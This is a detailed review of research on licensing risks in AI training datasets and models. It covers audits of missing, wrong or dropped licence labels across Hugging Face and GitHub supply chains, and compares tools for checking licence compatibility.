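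| ImageNet | Non-commercial research and education only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cityscapes | Non-commercial use only; no redistribution of the data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| MS COCO, annotations | CC BY 4.0 | Allowed, with credit | Allowed, with credit | Allowed, with credit |
| MS COCO, images | Flickr's terms | Not cleared | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| FFHQ | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
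| VGGFace2 | A non-commercial Creative Commons licence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Rajbahadur and colleagues found a potential risk of violation in all six datasets, except for MS COCO's annotations. This exception is of limited use to a firm that wants to train an image-recognition model, because the firm also needs the photographs.

The study's results table marks commercial distribution as allowed for two datasets with non-commercial terms, which looks like a mistake. It may come from reading permission to share the data as permission to share it for money. A firm that relied on those entries and sold copies would probably breach the licences. The study also gives VGGFace2's licence as CC BY-NC in one place and as a non-commercial share-alike licence in another. The difference doesn't affect the three commercial uses, but it would matter to a university that wanted to share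 an adapted version.

The first version of the study, from November 2021, found a risk in only five of the six datasets. That finding changed within months under the same general approach, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on how the lawyer reads vague terms, and that two firms could follow the same steps and reach different conclusions.

ImageNet's terms show why the lawyer needs to record duties as well as rights. Anyone who requests access from ImageNet agrees to "defend and indemnify" its team, Princeton and Stanford against any claim arising from that person's use of the database, including any copies of copyrighted images. If a photographer sued Princeton over a company researcher's use of a picture, the researcher would have to cover the cost. The company would too, because the terms also bind a for-profit employer, and the researcher has to confirm that they have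 authority to sign for it. Colleagues must agree to the terms before they get access, so even a laboratory doing permitted research could breach the terms by putting ImageNet on a shared drive.

Practitioners who gave feedback on the method complained about the manual effort, as the CIFAR-10 example would suggest. Later researchers have tried to automate part of the tracing. Benjamin and colleagues had already pointed out that unclear terms may lead careful developers to give up data they had every right to use, while less scrupulous ones take it and gain an advantage. Benjamin's group expects small and medium-sized firms to suffer most, since a new start-up has little to lose and a large company can afford a lawsuit.

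### How much weight the results can bear

Tracing a dataset's sources affects the overall result less than the CIFAR-10 example suggests. Going by the licences in the study, ImageNet, Cityscapes, FFHQ and VGGFace2 all have non-commercial terms of their own, so an engineer could have warned the firm after reading one page for each. The terms of source websites decide the outcome only for CIFAR-10 and for MS COCO's photographs, and the method's legal basis is weakest in those two cases.

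Rajbahadur and colleagues assume that someone who uses a dataset implicitly enters into an agreement with the websites its data came from. This seems doubtful, because website terms normally bind only the people who agreed to them. A developer who downloads CIFAR-10 from Toronto today has had no dealings with AltaVista, which closed in 2013. Benjamin and colleagues describe rights of access to databases as "in personam", meaning enforceable only against particular people. The *Montreal Data License (MDL)* does treat anyone who uses the data as having accepted its terms, but users can at least find that licence alongside the data. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images may have breached a search engine's terms in 2006 without passing the obligation on to everyone who later used the pictures.

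The method can also miss the people with the strongest claims. A search engine doesn't normally own the photographs it finds, so even if all seven sets of website terms had been permissive, a firm would still not have had the photographers' permission. The warning about CIFAR-10 is therefore sound, but the photographers' copyright is a better reason for it.

Rajbahadur and colleagues do not examine the licences of individual images, which matter for the two Flickr-based datasets whose makers recorded them. The terms of MS COCO, as quoted on a Hugging Face dataset card, state that its makers do not own the copyright in the images and that users must follow Flickr's terms. Chen and colleagues treat those terms as ruling out commercial use, although they recognise that pictures on Flickr may have different licences. Another copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has a field for each photograph's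 licence, with eight categories ranging from US government works to a licence that forbids both commercial use and adaptations. A firm could use that field to keep the photographs under CC BY, which it would have discarded under the strictest-term rule. If it relied on the card's overall label, "cc-by-4.0", it would also keep photographs whose licences forbid commercial use.

FFHQ has even better records. NVIDIA's *FFHQ dataset* lists every photograph's author, licence, upload date and the date NVIDIA collected it. NVIDIA writes that it took only images "under permissive licenses", but it counts CC BY-NC as permissive, which a software lawyer would not. In *FFHQ Dataset*, an investigation for the project Exposing.ai, Harvey (2023) found that almost half the images have a non-commercial licence. The rest are under CC BY or free of copyright restrictions.

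A firm might therefore collect the usable originals from Flickr without relying on NVIDIA's licence. NVIDIA's non-commercial term can restrict only material in which NVIDIA holds rights, and its automatic cropping may not have created any such rights. But some originals are no longer available. Harvey found that owners had deleted or made private 7,734 of FFHQ's 67,646 source photographs by August 2023, up from 3,262 in 2019. A Creative Commons licence survives the deletion, but NVIDIA's record may then be the main evidence that the photographer granted it.

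The study also leaves out copyright exceptions such as fair use, which could free a firm from FFHQ's non-commercial term but might not free it from a contract such as ImageNet's. It wrongly states that EU law allows data mining only for non-commercial purposes. One of the EU's two mining exceptions covers commercial mining unless the rightholder has opted out. Benjamin and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2019, when they wrote that the coming EU exception would apply only to research institutions.

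For these reasons, the method works better as a warning system than as a test of legality. A firm that can easily drop a dataset may accept a cautious rule, but one that depends on the dataset needs to know who could sue and over which right. A combined table of the strictest terms does not show this. Rajbahadur and colleagues also chose the six datasets because developers use them often, so the sample cannot show how common such problems are.

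### Changes to the terms

Most of the terms that affect the results have changed little. CIFAR-10 still has only the request for citation, and ImageNet still has its non-commercial limit and indemnity clause. MS COCO's annotations and images remain under separate terms. For VGGFace2, *VGG & VGG2*, a guide from the University of Central Florida, says users need an account and sends them to Oxford University's site for the licence.

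NVIDIA changed the FFHQ page while Rajbahadur and colleagues were still revising their study. According to Harvey, it added advice on 8 March 2022 against using the dataset for facial recognition. The advice is not part of the Creative Commons licence, which still applies. NVIDIA allows only non-commercial use of its *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* and lists FFHQ among their training data. This restriction fits a strict reading of the dataset's licence, but NVIDIA may have had other reasons for it, since it invites businesses to ask for a separate licence.

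Cityscapes' terms have changed the most. An older copy of the *License agreement* on GitHub has five conditions and offers the data to "academic and non-academic entities" for non-commercial purposes. These conditions remain, but the current *Terms and Conditions* put a much longer contract with the Max Planck Society above them. Users must register and belong to an organisation that pursues scientific interests. Their permission lasts only as long as their account, which the Society can close at its discretion. German law governs the agreement.

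The two parts are not fully consistent. The old licence is still open to non-academic users, some of whom the new terms would exclude. It also still allows people to share models trained on the data, provided that nobody can recover the pictures from them and nobody uses the models commercially. Under one new clause, users must delete personal data once they no longer need it for "the above-mentioned commercial purposes". The terms mention no commercial purposes before that point, so "scientific" was presumably the intended word.

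Someone who downloaded Cityscapes under the old licence probably keeps the old terms, because they had no clause allowing the dataset's makers to change them. But the Cityscapes page does not give the date of the change, so a firm that downloaded the files years ago would need an archived copy of the page and a record of its own download to know which agreement it had accepted.

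## How often are dataset licences missing, wrong or dropped?

Rajbahadur and colleagues traced six datasets by hand. Other researchers later audited thousands, and their main results range from under 1% to over 95%. These audits counted different things, only some of which are breaches of a licence: datasets with no licence label, labels that contradict the dataset maker's own terms, permissive labels without the licence text, and labels that change between a dataset and an application.

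### Missing and wrong labels

In 2023, Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a general language model to follow instructions or do a particular task. The datasets came from 44 collections that experts chose because developers used them widely. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, an index of machine-learning research. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself, not only to the accompanying code.

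The hosting sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, depending on the site. The annotators found a licence somewhere for all but 31%, so many makers had stated terms that the hosting sites did not show.

Mahari and colleagues also sorted the licences by permitted use. They reported that 66% of the Hugging Face labels they analysed were in a different category from the dataset author's own licence, although their results table gives 65%, or 1,203 datasets. The figure includes missing labels as well as wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels is smaller.

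| Hugging Face label compared with the annotators' finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Same category | 655 |
| No label, though the makers had stated terms | 894 |
| A label, though the annotators found no licence for the data | 175 |
| Commercial use allowed, though the makers had restricted it | 122 |
| Other mismatches | 12 |

Of the 569 datasets with a licence label on Hugging Face, 309 (54%) were labelled with the wrong category. The worst error for a firm is a label that allows commercial use when the dataset's makers had prohibited it. The annotators found 122 of these, about a quarter of all labels that allowed commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think such errors often happen because contributors mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

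Even a quarter may be too high, because the audit treated OpenAI's ban on building competing models as a non-commercial licence, and that ban may not bind people who only download the data. OpenAI's terms were the second most common in the audit, so some of the 122 labels may match what the dataset's own maker allowed.

The percentages also depend heavily on a few large collections. Five of the 44 collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, and one collection of code edits counts as 277 datasets. The auditors deliberately kept datasets that appeared in more than one collection. One uploader's mistake could therefore shift the results by several percentage points.

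Missing licences were already becoming less common by the time of the audit. Most of the datasets released before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. Terms also became stricter, with 61% of the 2023 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use, against an average of 20% in earlier years.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face still had no recognisable licence tag. The count includes obscure uploads, so it doesn't show that licence labelling has become worse among popular datasets.

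### Permissive labels without the licence text

In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada posted *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, an audit of how often datasets and models are labelled with a permissive licence but lack the text and notices that licence requires. They linked datasets to the Hugging Face models trained on them, and those models to the GitHub applications that load them. Of the 124,278 chains they found, they kept the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive software licence label (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

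These chains contain 1,015 datasets. The researchers used ScanCode, a program that recognises licences, to look for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text. Only 36 datasets (3.5%) had the text, and 23 (2.3%) had both the text and a notice. Among models, 3.2% had both. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven (1.5%) had both.

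ScanCode read only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README. The team compared this shortcut with full scans of 345 datasets. It had completely missed the licence in five, so licence text does seem to be absent from most of the datasets.

Applications did much better, with both elements in 74.2% of cases, but the way the team chose them exaggerates the difference. The team took each dataset's licence label from its Hugging Face page but each application's from a scan of the application's own files, so an application without any licence in its files could not enter the sample. The gap was still large before the team filtered by licence, when 96.5% of datasets and 39.8% of applications had no licence file. The team's plausible explanation is that GitHub users conventionally add a licence file, while Hugging Face users record the licence as a tag on the item's page.

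Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text and notices, reuse may fall outside the licence and revert to default copyright. This seems too strong when the dataset's own maker chose the tag, because makers can't breach their own licence and a court could well read "MIT" as a reference to the standard text. It is more clearly a breach if somebody else re-uploads the data and leaves out a notice that came with it. The audit does not separate makers from re-uploaders, so 96.5% is not a rate of breach. Still, missing notices leave a careful firm with nothing to copy into its own product.

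The researchers also took the few datasets and models that had both elements and searched for the same copyright notice at the next step in the chain. It appeared in the model for 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (27.6%) and in the application for 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

This is better evidence of careless attribution, but it is still not a count of breaches. The team identified applications by finding Python code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the application's own files may contain no copy of the model that would need a notice.

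### Terms that disappear along the supply chain

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined whether restrictions on a dataset or model reappear on the items built from it. The team collected licence data on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and searched GitHub for applications that used the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then used LicenseRec, a tool they built for the study, to check the licence labels on each linked pair against a table of compatible licences.

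Researchers counted a licence violation in 17.5% of the links from a dataset to a model (13,921 of 79,667). The often-quoted figure of 35.5% (128,568 of 362,424) is for links from a model to an application. Nearly all of the applications in violation had a permissive label although the model had a stricter one. Both rates leave out links where either licence was unknown.

The 35.5% rate depends mostly on one type of licence. In 109,214 cases, the model had a machine-learning licence that forbids listed uses, such as OpenRAIL, while the application was labelled with a permissive licence. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. When the researchers repeated the comparison using the European Commission's table of compatible licences, the rate was 3.2%. It was 1.1% when they used a table from an earlier academic study.

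Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that the older tables don't cover machine-learning licences. But they also say that these licences usually require an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's code has a different licence. A developer can therefore comply by including the model's terms alongside their own MIT-licensed code, so the permissive label alone does not prove that they left those terms out.

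The group's July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, followed complete chains from dataset to model to application. Jewitt and colleagues began with 294,012 candidate chains and removed those whose model served only as the basis for other models, and those with a licence name they could not classify. The remaining 232,270 chains contain 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. The team sorted the licences into seven categories, including permissive, copyleft, share-alike and unknown.

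Jewitt and colleagues found that 62.3% of the chains passed through at least one item with no declared licence. Among chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% continued to a model with a definite licence. They call this a form of licence laundering, because the model's label makes the rights look settled when nobody has established them. Their most extreme example is Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated labelled as MIT-licensed.

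The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the steps from an unlicensed dataset to a licensed model. One of them is ImageNet-1K, the most widely used part of ImageNet, which led to 243 models and 1,709 applications. But ImageNet does have terms, and they forbid commercial use. The study's "unknown" category includes datasets labelled "other", a tag that makers may choose because their terms are not on Hugging Face's list. So a dataset with "no declared licence" may still have terms that its label omits. For a commercial firm, this may be worse than a dataset with no terms, since the firm could be overlooking a prohibition.

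The remaining 87,639 chains had a known licence at every stage. In 37.5% of them, at least one category of licence disappeared, most often between the dataset and the model. Share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. Every other category that requires more than credit did so in fewer than 7%. Permissive licences reached the application in 95.1%.

The contrast between 4.7% and 95.1% fits indifference to dataset licences at least as well as deliberate relabelling. In the group's 2025 sample, about 91% of the links to applications ended in a permissive label. If developers chose a permissive licence out of habit and never looked at the training data, permissive terms would seem to survive about nine times in ten and share-alike terms would nearly always seem to disappear. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that some developers find terms they cannot satisfy and replace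 them, but labels alone can't show what a developer knew.

Matching licence terms may also be a coincidence. Only 0.9% of copyleft terms passed from dataset to model, but 39% passed from model to application. Copyleft is a familiar choice for software, so some application developers probably chose it for their own code without considering the model. The measure can also be too strict. The researchers report that only 86 of the 4,849 chains starting from Wikipedia kept both its copyleft and its share-alike terms, but Wikipedia offers most of its text under two licences, and anyone reusing it may choose either.

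Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. The wukong100m dataset's licence forbids commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models trained on it has a comparable restriction. The application ai-gradio uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model under CC BY-NC 4.0, but has no declared licence of its own. Anyone who runs that model copies its weights, so a firm that uses the model through ai-gradio could breach the non-commercial term without having seen it. This risk exists whether or not the weights contain training data.

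### One model and its 21 datasets

The team's main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Search tools and chatbots use models like this to find relevant documents. The model's page, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, has an Apache-2.0 label and a tag reading "21 datasets". Endor Labs' *sentence transformers all minilm l6 v2* has a copy of the model's metadata that lists most of these datasets, including questions people typed into Google, captions for Flickr photographs, and articles from the instruction site WikiHow.

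According to Jewitt and colleagues, nine of the 21 datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. A developer who checks only the model's label would see neither. Jewitt and colleagues also found in the February audit that the model's files lack the full Apache licence text.

An application that uses the model doesn't necessarily infringe copyright, because its developer copies the weights and not the datasets. The weights file is 91 megabytes, which leaves little room for copies of 21 datasets, although it could contain memorised fragments. The model outputs numbers, so it is unlikely to reproduce anyone's text.

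A single popular model can also affect a count of chains. The July study found 1,656 applications that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Each combination of a dataset, the model and an application is a separate chain, so this one model could produce up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the whole sample. Its nine unlicensed datasets could account for almost 15,000 of the chains with a missing licence. The 62.3% therefore gives far more weight to popular models than to obscure ones. That is reasonable for measuring how many applications a problem reaches, but it is not the share of models with unlicensed training data.

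### Copyleft code in datasets for code models

Code is a useful test of whether filtering by licence works, because software licences have much older conventions than dataset licences and many source files state their own terms in an opening comment. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) looked at several popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude copyleft code. By then the BigCode project had released a large dataset meant to avoid this problem, which *The Stack* (2022) describes as "permissively licensed source code".

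*An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) checked The Stack and five other datasets for copyleft code. The researchers downloaded up to 10,000 GitHub projects in each of several dozen programming languages, all under the GPL or AGPL, the best-known copyleft licences for software. They then used a digital fingerprint of each file to search the six datasets for exact copies.

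"An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets" compared 514 million files from six datasets with a collection of strong copyleft code and found 38 million exact matches. In The Stack, 16.1 million of 262.7 million files matched, or 6.1%. The rate was highest, at 22.8%, in The Pile, a mixed text collection whose makers did not filter its code by licence. Only The Stack and RedPajama, where the rate was 5.5%, were supposed to limit their code to permissive licences, so copyleft files in the other four don't contradict any claim by their makers.

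The method misses any file that has been altered, even if only its indentation changed, so the true number of copies must be higher. The number of breaches could still be much lower, because a GPL project may lawfully include a file that its author first released under MIT, and the same file in The Stack would then be correctly labelled. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not show who copied from whom.

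The opening comments are stronger evidence, because they usually come from the file's author. About 2.1 million files in The Stack, or 0.8%, had a comment that referred to the GPL or AGPL, even though their projects appeared to be permissively licensed. Across the six datasets, Katzy and colleagues also counted 11 million comments that discouraged copying without naming a copyleft licence. That number is doubtful, because one of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard BSD licence, which permits copying.

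Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for the earliest known appearance of each file in The Stack v2, the much larger successor to The Stack. They searched World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public software projects. Of the 583 million files in The Stack v2, 90 million appeared in more than one project. For 61 million of those, the dataset credited a different project from the one where the file was first known to appear.

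A wrong origin often makes no difference to the licence, because the listed project and the true one may have the same kind of terms. Jahanshahi and Mockus found about 2.9 million files that came from projects with a restrictive licence but that The Stack v2 listed as permissive (1.0 million) or as having no licence (1.9 million). These files make up 12.9% of those with a wrong origin and a different licence, and 0.5% of the whole dataset. Some may be wrongly flagged, since a project's licence does not always cover every file in it.

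Unlicensed code may be a larger problem for The Stack v2 than hidden copyleft code. The dataset includes files with no detected licence and lets authors opt out, but copyright law reserves all rights in such files by default. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) took code from The Stack v2 and kept only projects in which every detected licence was open. This removes the unlicensed files, but it relies on The Stack v2's licence detection, so a copyleft file copied into an MIT project could still get through.

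### Why the figures differ

Each headline figure has its own denominator and its own definition of a problem.

| Audit | Headline figure | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues, 2023 | 66% | 1,858 fine-tuning datasets | Hugging Face label missing or in another category |
| Jewitt and colleagues, September 2025 | 35.5% | 362,424 links from model to application | Labels that the team's table treats as incompatible |
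| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | 96.5% | 1,015 datasets with a permissive label | Licence text missing |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 62.3% | 232,270 chains | At least one item without a declared licence |
| Katzy and colleagues, 2024 | 6.1% | 263 million files in The Stack | Identical file in a GPL or AGPL project |
| Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025 | 0.5% | 583 million files in The Stack v2 | Wrong origin recorded; earliest known project has a restrictive licence |

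The same team found that 0.4% of machine-learning licences survived from model to application in its 2025 study and 4.2% in its July 2026 study, but the two studies selected models differently. The earlier sample included popular models whether or not their training data was known, while the later one included only models with a declared dataset.

The 2025 and July 2026 studies by Jewitt's group compare the labels on linked items, but a changed label matters legally only if the original term had to carry over. For share-alike terms, that depends on whether a model's weights are an adaptation of the training data, which Szkalej and Senftleben think is unlikely under EU law. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch text collection for commercial and non-commercial models, leaves out all share-alike data on the opposite assumption. Many of the 14,939 chains in which share-alike terms disappeared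 probably involve a breach if that assumption is right, but most probably don't if Szkalej and Senftleben are right.

This kind of measurement works even less well for non-commercial terms. CC BY-NC does not clearly require a model trained on the data to have a non-commercial label. A university could train a model for research and publish it under MIT without breaching the dataset's licence, yet the July study would count the term as lost. The study would count the term as preserved if a company trained a product on the same data and labelled the model CC BY-NC, even though the company would probably be in breach.

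*Dynaword* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, warns that the licence on a Hugging Face dataset sometimes covers only the packaging, metadata and annotations. Text could therefore carry matching permissive labels at every stage of a chain even though its authors never licensed it.

The largest gap in the evidence is that audits of complete chains cannot include models whose developers don't declare their training data. Jewitt and colleagues report that only 136,890 (7.1%) of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 declared their training datasets in the site's metadata. They then kept only models linked to an application on GitHub. Nobody knows whether the remaining 93% would have more or fewer licence problems, because developers who declare their data may be more careful about licences, or may have less to lose by declaring it.

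Outside Hugging Face, too, developers seldom document how they dealt with licences. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of how confidently models complete code, checked the documentation of 18 models because it planned to use copyleft projects as code they had not seen in training. Only the documentation for LLaMA and StarCoder 2 gave enough detail to conclude that the developers had filtered out such code.

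## Can software do the checking?

Companies that use open-source code have long had scanners, such as FOSSology and Black Duck, to check its licences. A scanner reads the file that lists the packages a software project depends on, looks up each package's licence and warns the developer if any conflict. These scanners are much less useful for AI, because a model has no such file for its training data. In their July 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues explain that developers declare datasets, if at all, in tags on a model's Hugging Face page. To find out which models an application uses, one has to search its code on GitHub, and package scanners don't trace links between the two sites.

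The licences are also harder for a program to recognise because so many are custom-written. For *LicenseGPT*, Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) collected dataset licences from ten hosting sites. After they removed duplicates and unreadable or expired texts, 500 remained, of which 354 were custom licences or official terms of use. Even the short names in metadata are inconsistent. Jewitt's team found 765 different licence names and could classify only 270, although the rest affected just 12% of the chains.

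### LicenseRec: looking up licences in a table

LicenseRec is a prototype that Jewitt and colleagues built for their 2025 study. (A different tool, also called LicenseRec, checks ordinary open-source packages.) The team treated each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something the other prohibits, such as sharing source code. The team started with an existing compatibility table for software licences, added Creative Commons' own rules, and worked out the entries for machine-learning licences by hand.

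A developer using LicenseRec enters the licence they want for a model or application and the licences of everything they built it from. If the chosen licence conflicts with any of these, LicenseRec finds the licences that every source allows. It then removes any that are not on the developer's list of acceptable licences and ranks the rest by how often real projects use them.

Suppose a developer trains a model on one dataset under CC BY-SA 4.0 and another under CC BY-NC 4.0, and wants to publish the weights. The next table applies Creative Commons' rules to some possible licences for the model, assuming the weights are an adaptation of both datasets.

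| Licence for the model | Satisfies the share-alike term | Keeps the non-commercial term |
|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | No | No |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes | No |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Yes |
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No | Yes |

Combining the terms in CC BY-NC-SA would not work, because the first dataset's share-alike term rules out adding a non-commercial restriction. No licence meets the terms of both datasets, so LicenseRec would stop without recommending one. The developer would have to drop a dataset or get separate permission from one of the makers. If the second dataset were under CC BY instead, the model could carry CC BY-SA.

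If the weights are not an adaptation, the developer could use CC BY-NC data as long as the training itself was non-commercial. LicenseRec compares only licences, so it cannot account for the purpose of the training.

Jewitt and colleagues report that LicenseRec can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts it flagged between models and applications, meaning that it found at least one type of licence the application could carry without a conflict. The figure for conflicts between datasets and models is 78.0%. These figures don't measure whether developers changed their licences or lawyers approved the changes. A compatible licence may also be unacceptable to the developer, for example if it is a copyleft licence and the firm wants to keep its code secret.

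Some of the conflicts that count as fixable may still involve a breach, because a compatible licence does not undo a commercial training run. Jewitt and colleagues write that a new label cannot fix a model trained on non-commercial data. But at least 35% of their dataset-to-model conflicts start from a dataset with a non-commercial term, and LicenseRec failed to find a compatible licence in only 22% of all cases, so it must have counted some of the non-commercial cases as fixable.

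The violation rate also depends on the choice of compatibility table, as the range of rates in the 2025 study showed. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, LiAgent, that uses a stricter rule. One AI agent extracts what each licence allows, forbids and requires, and a second corrects inconsistencies. LiAgent flags a conflict wherever the later licence is more permissive than the earlier one on any term. An MIT-licensed application that uses an Apache-2.0 model has a conflict under this rule because the two licences treat patents and attribution differently, whereas Jewitt's team puts both in a single permissive category.

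Wang and colleagues reported 60 of the licence conflicts LiAgent flagged to the developers of real projects. Developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those when the study appeared. The other 49 may include false alarms, but some developers may not have answered.

### NEXUS: following a dataset's sources

Someone has to tell LicenseRec which sources a model has. LG AI Research, part of the South Korean company LG, built a system that looks for a dataset's sources itself, much as an engineer does when tracing a licence by hand. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is called NEXUS and is a public database of legal-risk ratings produced by an AI agent, AutoCompliance.

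AutoCompliance starts from a dataset's web address and searches for pages and licence documents about it. A second component extracts the licence terms and the names of the dataset's sources from those pages. The sources can be other datasets, websites, or AI models and software that the dataset's makers used to generate or edit the data. AutoCompliance repeats the search for each source until it finds no more sources.

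A third component scores each item in the lineage on 18 criteria, mostly on a scale of one to five. The criteria include whether the licence allows commercial use, whether the data contains personal information and whether there are known legal disputes over it. For each criterion, the overall rating uses the lowest score from anywhere in the lineage. Datasets rated A are suitable for commercial use, those rated B are suitable for internal research, and those rated C are unsuitable for any use.

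Kim and colleagues tested the agent, AutoCompliance, on 216 of the 1,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face. Five legal experts looked up the sources and licence terms, compared their findings and agreed on an answer key. The team then compared the agent with five lawyers who had trained for similar tasks and divided the datasets among themselves. The accuracy score is the number of items that appear in both the answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either, so missed sources and wrong ones both lower it.

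| Measure | AutoCompliance | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding sources | 81.04% | 64.19% |
| Accuracy in finding licence terms | 95.83% | 87.73% |
| Average time per dataset | 53.1 seconds | 2,418 seconds |
| Average cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

The 29 cents covers only computer rental, not the cost of building the system or paying the licensed attorneys who, according to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, also check its findings. Still, the speed advantage matters, because few firms would pay a lawyer for 40 minutes' work on every dataset in a long lineage.

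The test measured how well AutoCompliance finds documents, but not whether its legal ratings are right. LG AI Research chose the 18 criteria and their weights. According to *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025), lawyers labelled the examples used to train the scoring component. LG combines the scores using what it calls a "proprietary formula", which makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check. The published scoring guide also seems to contain mistakes. Its section on where a firm may use the data instead covers how long an AI service may run, and its section on the duty to give notice of use largely repeats the one on who owns a model's outputs.

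The best-known finding from NEXUS is that, of 2,852 datasets that were commercially usable on their own terms, only 605 (21%) still were once AutoCompliance took their sources into account. The 21% is not the share of all popular datasets that are safe to use, because the 2,852 appear to include only those with at least one known source, and a dataset with no known sources cannot be ruled out this way.

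The other 2,247 datasets may still be lawful to use. Under the lowest-score rule, one source with unclear terms can lower a whole dataset's rating, even if a copyright exception would cover the copying. The terms of an AI model used to generate the data can also lower the rating, even if they do not bind the firm that downloads the dataset. AutoCompliance found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items it examined. A manual review found that most of the rest had no terms online.

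AutoCompliance can also make a dataset look safer than it is by missing a restrictive source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread through a lineage and that the ratings do not account for this uncertainty. The longest lineage had 16 steps. A firm could reasonably use NEXUS to decide which datasets its lawyers should look at first, but an A rating is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

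### ModelGo, LicenseGPT and a newer map

Other tools need more information from the user or do a smaller part of the work. ModelGo, released in 2024, checks the licences of the parts of a machine-learning project. Duan, Zhao and colleagues described its successor, MG Analyzer, in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) and presented it at a conference in 2026. The user writes a short description of the project in Python, listing the datasets and models, what happens to each, and whether the result is for internal use, sharing or sale. MG Analyzer works out which rights each step requires and reports possible breaches.

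The tool can therefore distinguish between uses that a comparison of labels would treat alike. In one test, Duan and colleagues combined two models under non-commercial Creative Commons licences. The tool reported errors for selling access to the combined model but not for selling text the model had generated, because the licences have no rule for a model's outputs. Duan's team interprets licences broadly to catch as many risks as possible, for instance by applying the GPL's terms on source code to weights and datasets. The team also uses the tool to show the advantages of its own new model licences, so a neutral comparison would need someone else to set the rules.

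LicenseGPT deals only with the wording of a licence. Four lawyers at the company where some of its developers work sorted the 500 licences into those that allow commercial use, those that forbid it and those that are unclear. Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned a small legal language model on these examples. It agreed with the lawyers on 64.3% of licences, up from 43.75% before fine-tuning. With different instructions, agreement fell as low as 4.8%. Even with the best instructions, a firm that relied on it alone would misclassify more than a third of licences.

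In a separate test on ten datasets, lawyers who used LicenseGPT took an average of six seconds per licence, compared with 108 seconds for lawyers without it, and reached the same conclusions. Ten datasets are too few to show that reviews this quick are safe, and two of the lawyers expected to save only about half their time in practice. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the results don't show whether a firm today would need a specialised model.

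*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) presents a three-dimensional map of 908,449 Hugging Face models and the links between them. An analyst can use it to trace a restrictive licence term back to the model it came from. The map's rule-based check flagged 55.46% of the models, but this figure includes models with missing or contradictory metadata as well as those with possible licence conflicts.

### Inventories that a program can read

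Developers could make checking easier by publishing a bill of materials, which lists a model's components in a standard format. SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, are two such formats. An SPDX file can list datasets, models and software, with their origins and licences, and record how they are connected. CycloneDX focuses more on security, such as known vulnerabilities, but also covers AI components. Jewitt and colleagues note that both formats can represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but "nothing populates them automatically".

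Somebody therefore has to fill in the details, and may not know them. Information about how developers built a model is usually scattered across documents written for people to read, and few models on Hugging Face even declare their datasets. Duan and colleagues also point out that neither format has standard terms for steps such as fine-tuning, or for the rights that a licence grants or withholds. Tan and colleagues want better fields for data sources in SPDX's dataset section.

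Jewitt and colleagues suggest generating the inventories automatically from metadata that hosting sites already have. This would save work but also copy any wrong licence labels into a document that looks more authoritative than a tag.

### Questions that software cannot answer

Every tool that checks for licence conflicts relies on assumptions about legal questions that courts have not settled, such as whether a model's weights are an adaptation of its training data. Jewitt and colleagues describe LicenseRec as fairly liberal and expect that a more cautious lawyer would find more violations. MG Analyzer's developers chose a cautious approach instead. A firm could therefore run both tools on the same model and get different results, even if both worked as intended.

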